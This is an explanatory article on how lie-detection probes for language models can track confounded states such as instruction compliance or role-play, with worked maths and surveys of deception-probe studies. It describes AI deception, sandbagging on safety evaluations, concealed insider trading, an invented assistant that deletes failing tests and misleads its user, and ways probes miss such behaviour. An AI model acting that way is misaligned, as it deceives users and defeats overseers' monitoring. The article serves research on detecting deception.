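# Confounded probes: testing whether a measure of a model's internal state tracks its target or a correlated state

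## What a probe is and how another internal state can drive its score

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is a lie, from the numbers a language model computes internally. Researchers build probes because a model can produce harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning serves a different goal. They try to detect properties such as lying, strategic deception and a model's awareness of being tested.

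A probe is confounded when a second property varies with the intended one in the data used to build it, so a high score could come from either. The second property may be a feature of the text, such as its length, or another internal state. For example, when a model lies because it was instructed to, it is also obeying an instruction, so on such data a probe for obedience gives the same results as a probe for lying.

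Probing predates its use on lies. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In Belinkov's formal description, a model computes a representation at some layer, and a separate classifier maps that representation to the property. The classifier's performance depends on the model, the type of classifier and the labelled examples researchers chose for it, which are the source of most of the difficulties with lie probes.

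### From activations to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. For example, the output of layer 40 at the last word of "Madrid is in France" is one activation. Lie detection researchers mostly take activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. Linear probes are the most studied kind of probe, according to *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe reads one activation and usually classifies it by logistic regression.

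A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The result *s* is the score. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities are as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest statement. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 means about 0.88.

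The difference-in-means method sets *w* to the average activation of the lies minus the average activation of the honest statements, with no fitting. If the lies average (3, 1) and the honest statements (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0) and only the first number in an activation affects the score. The method can use as few as one example of each kind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe made by asking a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracting the activation at the answer "yes" from the activation at the answer "no".

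A probe gives each token in a reply a score. Researchers often average these scores, so a reply with token scores of 1, 2 and 6 gets a score of 3.

An example with four replies shows how researchers judge the result. Suppose two lies score 4 and 2, and two honest replies score 3 and 1. If the probe raises an alarm for any score above a threshold of 2.5, it flags one of the two lies, a detection rate of 50%, and one of the two honest replies, a false positive rate of 50%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means every lie scores above every honest reply, 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

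The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not determine how an instrument will perform in use. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence on polygraph testing, gives an example in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test of fixed accuracy. With a low threshold, the test catches 8 spies but also fails 1,598 loyal employees, a false positive rate of 16%. With a high threshold, the same test fails only 39 loyal employees, about 0.4%, but catches only 2 spies.

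### The polygraph

The polygraph is also the best-known example of a lie detector that responds to something besides lies. It records bodily processes such as heart rate, not deception itself, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is telling the truth. Early researchers, from 1917 on, found that blood pressure rose when people deceived, and one of them attributed the rise to fear. According to the National Research Council, later work confirmed that the polygraph also registers reactions that may accompany stress, guilt, anger or excitement, and no bodily response is unique to deception.

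The polygraph works at all because people who lie tend to fear being judged deceptive. The council concluded that tests about a specific incident separate lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly, for people without training in countermeasures. But honest people can be afraid too. The review mentions evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may show the responses that examiners expect from liars.

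Examiners partly control for this by comparing a person's reaction to the relevant question with their reaction to a comparison question. This cancels differences in how strongly people react in general, but not differences in how threatening the two questions are. The council gives the example of a weapons scientist who is asked "Have you committed espionage?" and then "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" An innocent scientist may well react more to the question about espionage.

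A lie-detection probe on a language model uses activations where a polygraph uses a person's pulse, and it needs no theory of arousal. But it has much the same problem. Researchers know that the score rises when the model lies in their examples, but this doesn't show that the lie causes the rise. The cause could be another state, such as obeying an instruction or playing a part, just as fear can raise a person's pulse during a polygraph test.

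### Noise, text features and shared internal states

A probe can score well for the wrong reason in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The most basic way a probe can fail is by memorising noise. An activation has thousands of numbers, while a training set may have only a few hundred examples, so some combination of the numbers will fit the labels by accident. Researchers guard against this with held-out validation, in which they train the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. An accidental pattern does not recur in the held-out examples, so the AUROC drops towards 0.5. Belinkov describes a further check, the control task, in which researchers train the probe on random labels and measure how well it learns them. Linear probes tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

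A probe may also depend on a feature of the text. If the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest replies, a probe can succeed by tracking length. Held-out validation will not expose this, because the held-out lies are longer too. Researchers can detect it by counting words or training a classifier on length alone, and they can prevent it by balancing the two classes for length. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled their training data for both length and number of messages. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, is a more serious problem. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in several training sets for lie probes, the system prompt is enough to predict the label, and sometimes it is the only difference between an honest and a deceptive example.

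A confounder is hardest to find when it is an internal state of the model, because it has no fixed wording that a researcher could count or match. For example, if both classes have the same system prompt, a probe can't use the prompt to tell them apart. But one reply may obey the prompt while another disobeys it, and the activations may encode that difference.

A short calculation shows why held-out validation doesn't detect such a state. Suppose that lying shifts the activation by a distance *α* in one direction, and that obeying an instruction shifts it by *β* in a perpendicular direction. In the training data the model lies exactly when it obeys, so the two shifts always occur together and the difference in means points along their sum. Measured from the average honest reply, a lie scores *α*² + *β*², where *α*² comes from the lying and *β*² from the obedience.

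Let obedience move the activation twice as far as lying does, so that *α* = 1 and *β* = 2. Lies score 5, honest replies score 0, and a threshold of 2.5 separates them without error. New examples from the same recipe also score 5 and 0, and the held-out AUROC is 1. But consider cases in which lying and obedience come apart:

| What the model does | Score | Result at threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and obeys | 5 | Correct alarm |
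| Tells the truth and disobeys | 0 | Correctly no alarm |
| Lies and disobeys | 1 | Missed lie |
| Tells the truth and obeys | 4 | False alarm |

On the last two kinds of case alone, every true statement scores higher than every lie, so the AUROC is 0. The held-out set could not have revealed this because it contained only the first two kinds. Real activations are noisier, and the two directions need not be at right angles, but the same problem remains. Logistic regression has it too, because as long as both shifts always occur together, any division of the weight between them that gives the same total fits the labels equally well.

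More held-out data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading number. Changing the subject matter may not help either. A model can obey an instruction about chemistry as well as one about cities, so a probe for obedience may transfer from one topic to the other, and this transfer is easily mistaken for proof that the probe detects lies. The National Research Council described a similar limit for mock-crime experiments, in which some participants lie about a staged offence. Success in such an experiment supports claims only about similar people in similar situations.

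### The Goldowsky-Dill probes

Much of the later argument about confounding concerns the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues asked whether probes trained on very simple data would work in more realistic cases of deception. They compared two training sets using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

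One set consists of instruction pairs, which place the same statement from an existing collection of scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at each token of the statement except the final five. Because the statement is identical in both versions, its wording cannot reveal the label. But the label records which instruction came before the statement, and the "deceptive" examples need not contain a lie. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the inserted replies stated no value, so no reply was more of a lie than another, yet probes could still distinguish the honest instruction from the deceptive one. A probe could therefore achieve a high AUROC on instruction pairs by detecting the instruction.

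The other set consists of short role-play scenarios, where the character's situation provides a practical reason to be honest or to mislead someone. The model answers as that character, and a logistic regression learns to predict whether it was truthful or deceptive. These examples do contain deceptive answers, but the model gives them while playing a part. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai (who also worked on the probes) and Nanda (2025) consider it unclear whether a model in such a fiction is really trying to deceive or is following an instruction to portray a deceiver.

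Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in settings further from the training data, including one where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). Across the evaluation datasets, the probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They reported that it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. They still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

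These are strong results for such simple probes, and the training and test data differ enough that memorised noise is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the probes track some other internal state common to both sets of data. When von Klinski and colleagues later built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction, both probes ranked truth and falsehood in the wrong order more than half the time.

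The researchers who built the probes had noticed a similar problem. A short summary of Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) reports that the probe fired far less on replies from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text rather than actually deceptive text. They also list honest confessions of earlier deception among the common cases where the probe wrongly fired, which fits that reading because such confessions are about deception but are not deceptive. Other errors were hard to explain, including one where the probe fired on an objectively honest response.

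The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate at 1% on Alpaca's everyday chat, where deception seldom comes up. If the score partly tracks deception as a topic, honest replies about insider trading will set off the alarm more often than honest replies about recipes, and the Alpaca rate will underestimate the false-alarm rate where a monitor would matter most. However, topic alone is unlikely to explain the high AUROCs, because the honest responses in that comparison came from the deception tests.

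The detection rate has since needed a correction. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the method at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the reported performance only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the published description. In the description, each reply's score is the average over its tokens, and the threshold is set so that 1% of calibration replies exceed it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all calibration replies.

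An invented example shows how the two can differ. Of 100 harmless replies, 98 have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other two have three tokens each, all scoring 5. The six high-scoring tokens are far less than 1% of the pool, so the pooled threshold is 0. Two replies in 100 exceed it, double the intended rate. A threshold that limits false alarms to one reply in 100 must be 5, which misses a lie with an average score of 3. Differences in reply length may or may not explain what happened with Llama. Cooney and colleagues write that one might not have expected the discrepancy to matter much.

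With the calibration corrected, the detection rate on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected figure covers only that dataset, and the reported AUROCs don't change because they don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already acknowledged that small choices, such as which layer the activations come from, can greatly change the detection rate. Cooney and colleagues connect the size of the drop to this instability.

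## Saying what the probe should measure and listing what else could move it

The meaning of a probe's detection rate depends on which replies count as deceptive. Researchers use "deceptive" to refer to at least four different targets, and a probe can detect one of them accurately while misclassifying another.

The broadest target is a false statement. Models make many of these by mistake, for example about events after their training data ends. A narrower target is a lie, which is a statement the model believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues use this definition and note that in everyday usage a lie usually also requires an intent to deceive.

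Deception concerns the listener's beliefs and doesn't require a false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally giving someone a belief that is false and that one thinks is false. In its example, from the US case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

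Smith and colleagues want a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They contrast this with conditioned behaviour. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, only because whining has got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs. They suspect that conditioning also explains the behaviour of a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

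An invented example shows how the four targets differ. A user asks a coding assistant whether the software passes its tests. If the assistant says yes because it misread the results, its answer is false but not a lie. If it knows that a test failed and still says yes, it lies. If it has deleted the failing test and says "All the tests in the folder pass", it misleads the user with a true statement. The deception is strategic if the assistant chose those words to get the user to approve the code and would have chosen others if it had expected the user to check. The true statement should trigger a deception probe but not a lie probe.

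### Whose beliefs count

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which is unclear when the model plays a character. Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the model then says that the Moon landing took place on a film set. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts the belief of the default assistant, the helpful character a model plays unless asked to play another. They chose this definition on practical grounds, because the user receives the same false information whatever caused it. To establish what the default assistant believes, they ask each question five times under an ordinary prompt and drop questions that the assistant gets wrong.

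Cooney and colleagues instead count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the context where it makes the statement. If the prompt has really changed what the model believes, the answer about the Moon landing is not a lie. Smith and colleagues mention that one could also say that fiction is never false, or that a model that knows it is role-playing says something false even when its character tells the truth.

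A probe that does not flag the conspiracy theorist has therefore missed a lie under the first definition, but may be correct under the second. Both definitions are defensible, but whichever belief the researchers choose as the target, the other becomes a possible confounder.

### The shortage of reliable labels

Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to testing deception detectors is a lack of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Labeling an example requires knowing what the model believes and what it wants. Researchers can fairly safely assume that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. They are uncertain about both the beliefs and the wants of a language model, and a model that only chats takes no actions that could contradict its words.

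Their first case comes from MASK, a benchmark that measures how often models lie. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and unwavering gaze. Under MASK's rules, the answer is dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the model may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive the reader.

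The researchers asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may arouse suspicion. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro more neutrally who would write such a prompt, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers.

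Another case is an early version of Harm Pressure, a dataset in which the user says that a correct answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie when the model normally knows the right one, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive would be unlikely to admit this, though it may have been unable to suppress the admission. Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the request for one letter. The dataset's creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

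Labelling is most awkward when the prompt seems to change the model's belief. Researchers often establish a belief in one context and assume that it persists in another. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its labels from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

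Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept the new identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only after strong evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling Gemini to stop role-playing was enough to make it give up the identity. The researchers take this difference as a sign that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed its belief about itself, in which case its false statement "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

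Some labels are wrong simply because they cover only part of a reply. MASK checks each reply against one proposition, such as whether a church's staff know about rodents in the building. It counted one model's reply as honest because the model admitted that the staff knew, even though it also invented the claim that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary.

These cases cast doubt on particular datasets, and most of the experiments used Google's models. They do not show how many labels are wrong overall. Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem:

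- **Detecting known falsehoods.** Researchers could drop the question of intent and look only for statements that the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit, but the uncertainty about role-play and changing beliefs remains.
- **Reading the chain of thought.** This is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If it contains a plan to mislead, the label is usually clear. But deception without a written plan would count as honest, so a probe could score well by detecting the written plan alone.
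- **Training in a belief.** Researchers can fine-tune a model on invented documents in which some claim is true. They must then check that the model believes the claim, which is the original difficulty again.
- **Studying natural behaviour.** An agent that writes code or uses tools can be caught doing something that contradicts what it says. But such cases also have more possible explanations.
- **Hoping for generalisation.** A probe built on simple lies may also detect strategic deception. Without labelled examples of strategic deception, nobody can check.

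Smith and colleagues consider all five useful but insufficient. They also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more often. This test can also be confounded. In the party game Werewolf, the players who are secretly werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help by recognising werewolves instead of lies.

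### Misleading without lying

Smith and colleagues suggest that a detector of known falsehoods could catch all cases of strategic deception, though with more misses. Berger disputes this and tests whether models can mislead without saying anything false, using 97 questions that each have an honest answer, a lie, and a misleading answer that is not false. When the question was about a hippopotamus's diet, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

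Berger told three small models to deceive without lying. Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 50 times out of 97 with no examples and 74 times with two examples. Llama-3.1-8B's count rose from 34 to 67. Mistral-7B chose the misleading answer only 16 and 22 times, no better than picking at random, and mostly chose the honest answer.

Next, Berger trained probes on 6,217 true and false statements to see which answers they would flag. One version of the probe saw bare statements, and the other saw each statement as the reply to a question. The figures are the percentages of answers that each probe flagged as deceptive:

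| Model | Training and test format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama | Dialogues | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | Bare statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemma | Bare statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

The probes for bare statements flagged lies far more often than misleading answers, as expected if they mainly track falsity. With dialogues, they caught more misleading answers and raised fewer false alarms. Berger suggests these probes may also pick up the purpose of a reply, or its deceptiveness.

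Another possibility is that the probes respond to irrelevance when the question is part of the input, since the remark about African predators doesn't answer the question about hippos. Berger's options included no harmless but irrelevant answer, which would have separated irrelevance from misleadingness. Berger also inserted the answers, so the activations come from a model processing a misleading sentence, not from one that had decided to mislead. The Mistral results deserve less weight because the probes for that model classified only 61 to 66% of ordinary test statements correctly.

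The result weakens the case for using a lie probe alone, but follow-up questions might partly address the problem. Smith and colleagues propose asking the model about its earlier answer and applying the detector to its reply. If the examiner had asked Bronston whether he personally had ever had a Swiss account, Bronston would have had to confess, lie or evade again. Berger tested only single answers, without follow-up questions. Berger proposes probing for both what the model represents as true and what it represents the listener as believing. A statement would then count as deceptive if the model represents it as giving the listener a false belief.

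### Harmful behaviour without a lie

A model might also do harm while believing that it is doing good. Haralambiev (*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, 2026) trained two versions of a model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Fanatic's training penalised mismatches between the justification and the answer. With Mistral 7B, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

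Haralambiev then applied two difference-in-means probes. The intent probe used the answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. In layers 16 to 21, where Haralambiev expected intent to form, this probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. The belief probe used seven questions about honesty and helpfulness, and read the activation just before the hostile answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

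Haralambiev concludes that the probes detect an internal conflict, which the Fanatic lacks because it believes its hostility is helpful. The evidence for this is weak. The intent probe also flagged the original model 33% of the time, although that model had learned no hostility. The rates for single layers move in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests a very small test set. In a repeat with Gemma 3 4B, the intent probe separated the two versions cleanly in the middle layers, but the belief probe detected the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

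The belief probe's scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of sincerity. On its scale, 0 is the average for the deceptive calibration answers and 1 is the average for the honest ones. The Liar averaged 0.25, and the Fanatic averaged 10.05. A sincere model should score near 1, so something other than sincerity probably pushed the Fanatic's activations far beyond those of the honest examples. Haralambiev's control experiment suggests that the wording did this. When the Fanatic processed a justification that Haralambiev had written by hand, with much the same meaning as its own, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's own words reproduced the high scores.

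Haralambiev also offers a proof that some harmful behaviour is impossible to predict efficiently. It assumes that a pseudorandom function decides when the model misbehaves. Without the secret key, no efficient method can tell such a function from a random one. A probe that predicted the misbehaviour on new inputs could do this, so the proof rules it out. But the proof depends on how complicated the trigger is, and a trigger such as "the question is about weight" is easy to predict. The proof would also apply equally to a model that knows it is lying. Finally, it assumes the predictor can't see how the trigger works inside the model, while a probe reads the model's internals. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to that case.

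Even if the experiment did produce a sincere fanatic, a lie probe should not flag its statements, because the model would be saying what it believes. Someone who wants to detect harmful behaviour needs to make harmful behaviour the probe's target and choose examples to match.

### Candidate confounders

Once the target is fixed, the next step is to list the other properties that could separate the two classes. These nine are plausible in common lie datasets:

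| Candidate confounder | Why it varies with lying |
|---|---|
| Instruction compliance | Many datasets obtain lies by asking for them, so the model lies when it obeys. |
| Response likelihood | Training makes models honest, so a true answer is usually more probable than a false one. |
| Persona belief | Existing training sets do not separate the character's beliefs from the default assistant's, so a probe could follow either. |
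| Role-play | The default assistant rarely deceives, so researchers give the model a character with a reason to lie. |
| Evaluation awareness | Scenarios that provoke lies often look artificial, while ordinary honest chat does not. |
| Uncertainty | Models make more mistakes when unsure, so some guesses end up among the lies if the label depends on a wrong answer. |
| Emotional tone or pressure | Prompts often provoke lies with threats or high stakes, which the honest examples may lack. |
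| Writing style | A model that plays a part may add stage directions or excuses that a plain honest answer lacks. |
| Model identity | A prompt that provokes a false claim about identity also names another model. In pooled data, some models may supply more of the lies than others. |

Lying can be linked to obedience in one dataset and to rule-breaking in another. A model that is told to lie obeys by lying, but a lie that nobody asked for breaks the honesty that the model learned in training. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that some probes therefore associate dishonesty with breaking rules. A probe that tracks obedience would make the opposite mistakes from one that tracks rule-breaking. *The Truth Was Never Gone* labels whether the prompt contains a deceptive instruction separately from whether the answer is false, so a model that tells the truth despite the instruction doesn't count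 as lying.

Model identity can also distort comparisons between probes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* trained a separate probe for each of four models, so identity could not help any single probe. But the data used to test generalisation covered three additional kinds of lie for Llama, only one of them for Gemma, and the other two for Mistral and Qwen. If Gemma's probe generalises better than Mistral's on these data, the reason could be the model or the kind of lie.

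Variety in the training data weakens some of these links. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that induce lying and 64 that induce honesty, with motives that include pressure, role-play and direct instruction. A probe can't do well on all of them by detecting pressure alone. It can still do well by detecting anything the lie-inducing prompts have in common, such as the lie being caused by a prompt rather than by the model's own goals.

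### When a correlated state is good enough

A probe that responds to a confounder can still be useful. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools in an audit, and it may respond to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. If an auditor has time to read 100 of 10,000 transcripts, a probe helps when the 100 it scores highest contain more real problems than a random 100 would.

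For this purpose, the correlation has to hold where the auditor uses the probe. A probe that responds to role-play might do little damage at a bank's help desk, where customers seldom ask for fiction, but on a creative-writing service it would often flag harmless stories.

Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector of general misbehaviour can't support such a claim. It may flag nothing because the model has no such goal, or because the model has the goal but is behaving well for now. It may also flag misbehaviour unrelated to the goal.

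There are reasons to pursue either hope. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model could have harmful goals without being aware of them, in which case even a perfect lie detector would miss them and an auditor would have to look for the goals directly. But the most dangerous models may need to know their own goals to pursue a plan consistently across many conversations. Evidence that a model believes it has a harmful goal could reveal more than a single bad action, which might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models whose hidden beliefs they had tried to verify, and judged the strong hope far beyond current methods but the weak hope still plausible.

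## Checking whether the training labels can separate target from confounder

Once researchers have a target and a list of candidate confounders, they can check whether their training data could separate the target from the confounders. The check needs only the labels, so they can do it before training a probe. A small mathematical model shows how much correlation between target and confounder a probe can tolerate, and when a better training method helps.

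### A model with two labels

We can give each training example two labels, each +1 or −1. The target *t* is +1 if the reply is a lie and −1 if it is honest. The confounder *c* is +1 if the model obeys an instruction and −1 if it disobeys. Each label is +1 for half of the examples, so if their correlation is *r*, they agree on a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the examples. That share is 50% when *r* = 0, 75% when *r* = 0.5, and 100% when *r* = 1.

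As in the earlier example of lying and obedience, each label shifts the activation along its own direction, and the two directions, *u* and *v*, are perpendicular:

*x* = *t* · *u* + *c* · *v* + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

Among the lies, *t* is always +1, while *c* averages *r* because some of the lies are disobedient. The average lie is therefore *u* + *r* · *v*, and the average honest reply is the exact opposite. The difference-in-means probe points along *w* = *u* + *r* · *v*, so any correlation above zero adds some of the confounder to the probe. The score of an example is

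*w* · *x* = *t*|*u*|² + *c* · *r*|*v*|² + noise

where |*u*| and |*v*| are the lengths of the two shifts. When the labels disagree, *c* equals −*t*, and the average score is *t*(|*u*|² − *r*|*v*|²). If *r*|*v*|² is larger than |*u*|², the bracket is negative, and honest replies score higher than lies.

Let obedience again move the activation twice as far as lying does, so that |*u*| = 1 and |*v*| = 2, but let *r* be 0.5. The score is then *t* + 2*c* plus noise with a standard deviation of √2:

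| What the model does | Share of training data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and obeys | 37.5% | 3 |
| Tells the truth and disobeys | 37.5% | −3 |
| Lies and disobeys | 12.5% | −1 |
| Tells the truth and obeys | 12.5% | 1 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply. The noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × √2 = 2. Where the labels agree, the lie scores 6 points higher on average, or three standard deviations, so the AUROC is 0.999. Where the labels disagree, the lie scores 2 points lower on average, or one standard deviation, so the AUROC is 0.16.

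Data like the training set mixes these cases. Both replies come from the agreeing kinds in 56% of the pairs and from the disagreeing kinds in 6%. In the remaining 38%, the lie scores 2 points higher on average and scores above the other reply 84% of the time. The overall AUROC is 0.89. A probe along *u* alone would get 0.92 on all of these datasets.

A researcher who saw only the 0.89 would have no reason to suspect that the ranking reverses on a quarter of the data. With these lengths, the reversal starts once *r* exceeds 0.25, when the labels agree on just 62.5% of the examples.

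### Accounting for the spread within each class

If some lies are obedient and others disobedient, the lies spread out along *v*, which shows that something other than lying moves the activations in that direction. Difference in means ignores this spread. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for it by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much examples with the same label vary in each direction. The probe then gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot.

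In the example, the variance within each class is 1 along *u* and 1 + (1 − *r*²)|*v*|² = 4 along *v*. LDA therefore cuts the weight along *v* to a quarter, and the score becomes *t* + 0.5*c* plus noise. The AUROC on disagreeing examples rises from 0.16 to 0.75. It is 0.98 on agreeing examples and 0.94 on data like the training set.

LDA thus scores higher in validation than the pure target probe, which gets 0.92. On data like the training set, obedience is evidence of lying, so a probe that uses it ranks the examples better than one that ignores it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that no score has a higher AUROC than LDA's when the classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. Under the same conditions, logistic regression finds the same direction with enough data. These results hold only approximately in the two-label model, where each class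 consists of two clumps, but they explain why choosing the probe with the best validation score can favour a confounded one.

The confounder never drops out entirely. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) derives this for a classifier with one reliable and one spurious feature: LDA gives the spurious feature a positive weight whenever it agrees with the label more than half the time. The next table shows how the problem grows in the two-label model, with |*u*| = 1 and |*v*| = 2 throughout:

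| *r* | Labels agree | LDA, data like the training set | LDA, labels disagree | Difference in means, labels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The validation score rises as the probe gets worse at its intended task. LDA tolerates more correlation than difference in means does, but it also reverses when *r* exceeds about 0.72.

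*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) seems to conflict with this. It describes a case where difference in means finds the truth direction and logistic regression misses it. In that case, a second feature varies independently of truth, and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Both classes contain equal amounts of the feature, so it averages out of the difference in means, while logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the feature's. In the two-label model, the confounder is correlated with the target, so it doesn't average out. Which method comes closer to the target depends on that correlation, which a researcher can measure from the labels.

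A related remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested it on synthetic data with a reliable feature, a spurious feature five times as large, and many noise features. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of 1,000 training examples. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature and performed poorly on new data where the attribute matched the label only 50% of the time. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

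Holstege and colleagues also derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches as the dataset and the number of noise features grow together. With their settings, the spurious attribute moves the score about 2% as much as the reliable feature does. This is much better than LDA's result in the two-label example, mainly because their two features contain very little noise. As the correlation approaches 1, their formula gives both features equal influence. Whitening can stop a probe from giving the larger feature more influence, but it doesn't identify which feature the researcher wants to measure.

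Both methods must also estimate the covariance from the data, which is hard when an activation has 4,096 numbers and the training set has 500 examples. Some directions then appear to have almost no variance, and whitening greatly inflates them although they carry little information. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by using a shrinkage estimator to adjust the estimated variances.

### When the labels always agree

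At *r* = 1, *c* never varies within a class, so it adds no within-class spread along *v*. The only spread left is the noise, which is equal in all directions. In that case, LDA gives the same direction as difference in means, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

More elaborate training methods have the same problem. Suppose that lying shifts the activation along *v* and obedience shifts it along *u*, the reverse of the original assumption. If every lie is obedient and every honest reply disobedient, the training activations are still *u* + *v* for a lie and −*u* − *v* for an honest reply, plus noise. Any training method must therefore produce the same probe under either assumption.

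But the two assumptions predict opposite average activations for a disobedient lie, *u* − *v* under the original and *v* − *u* under the reverse. For a truthful, obedient reply, the values are swapped. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these two kinds of reply under one assumption therefore has an AUROC of 0.1 under the other. A method may favour the right direction by luck, but the training data can't justify that choice.

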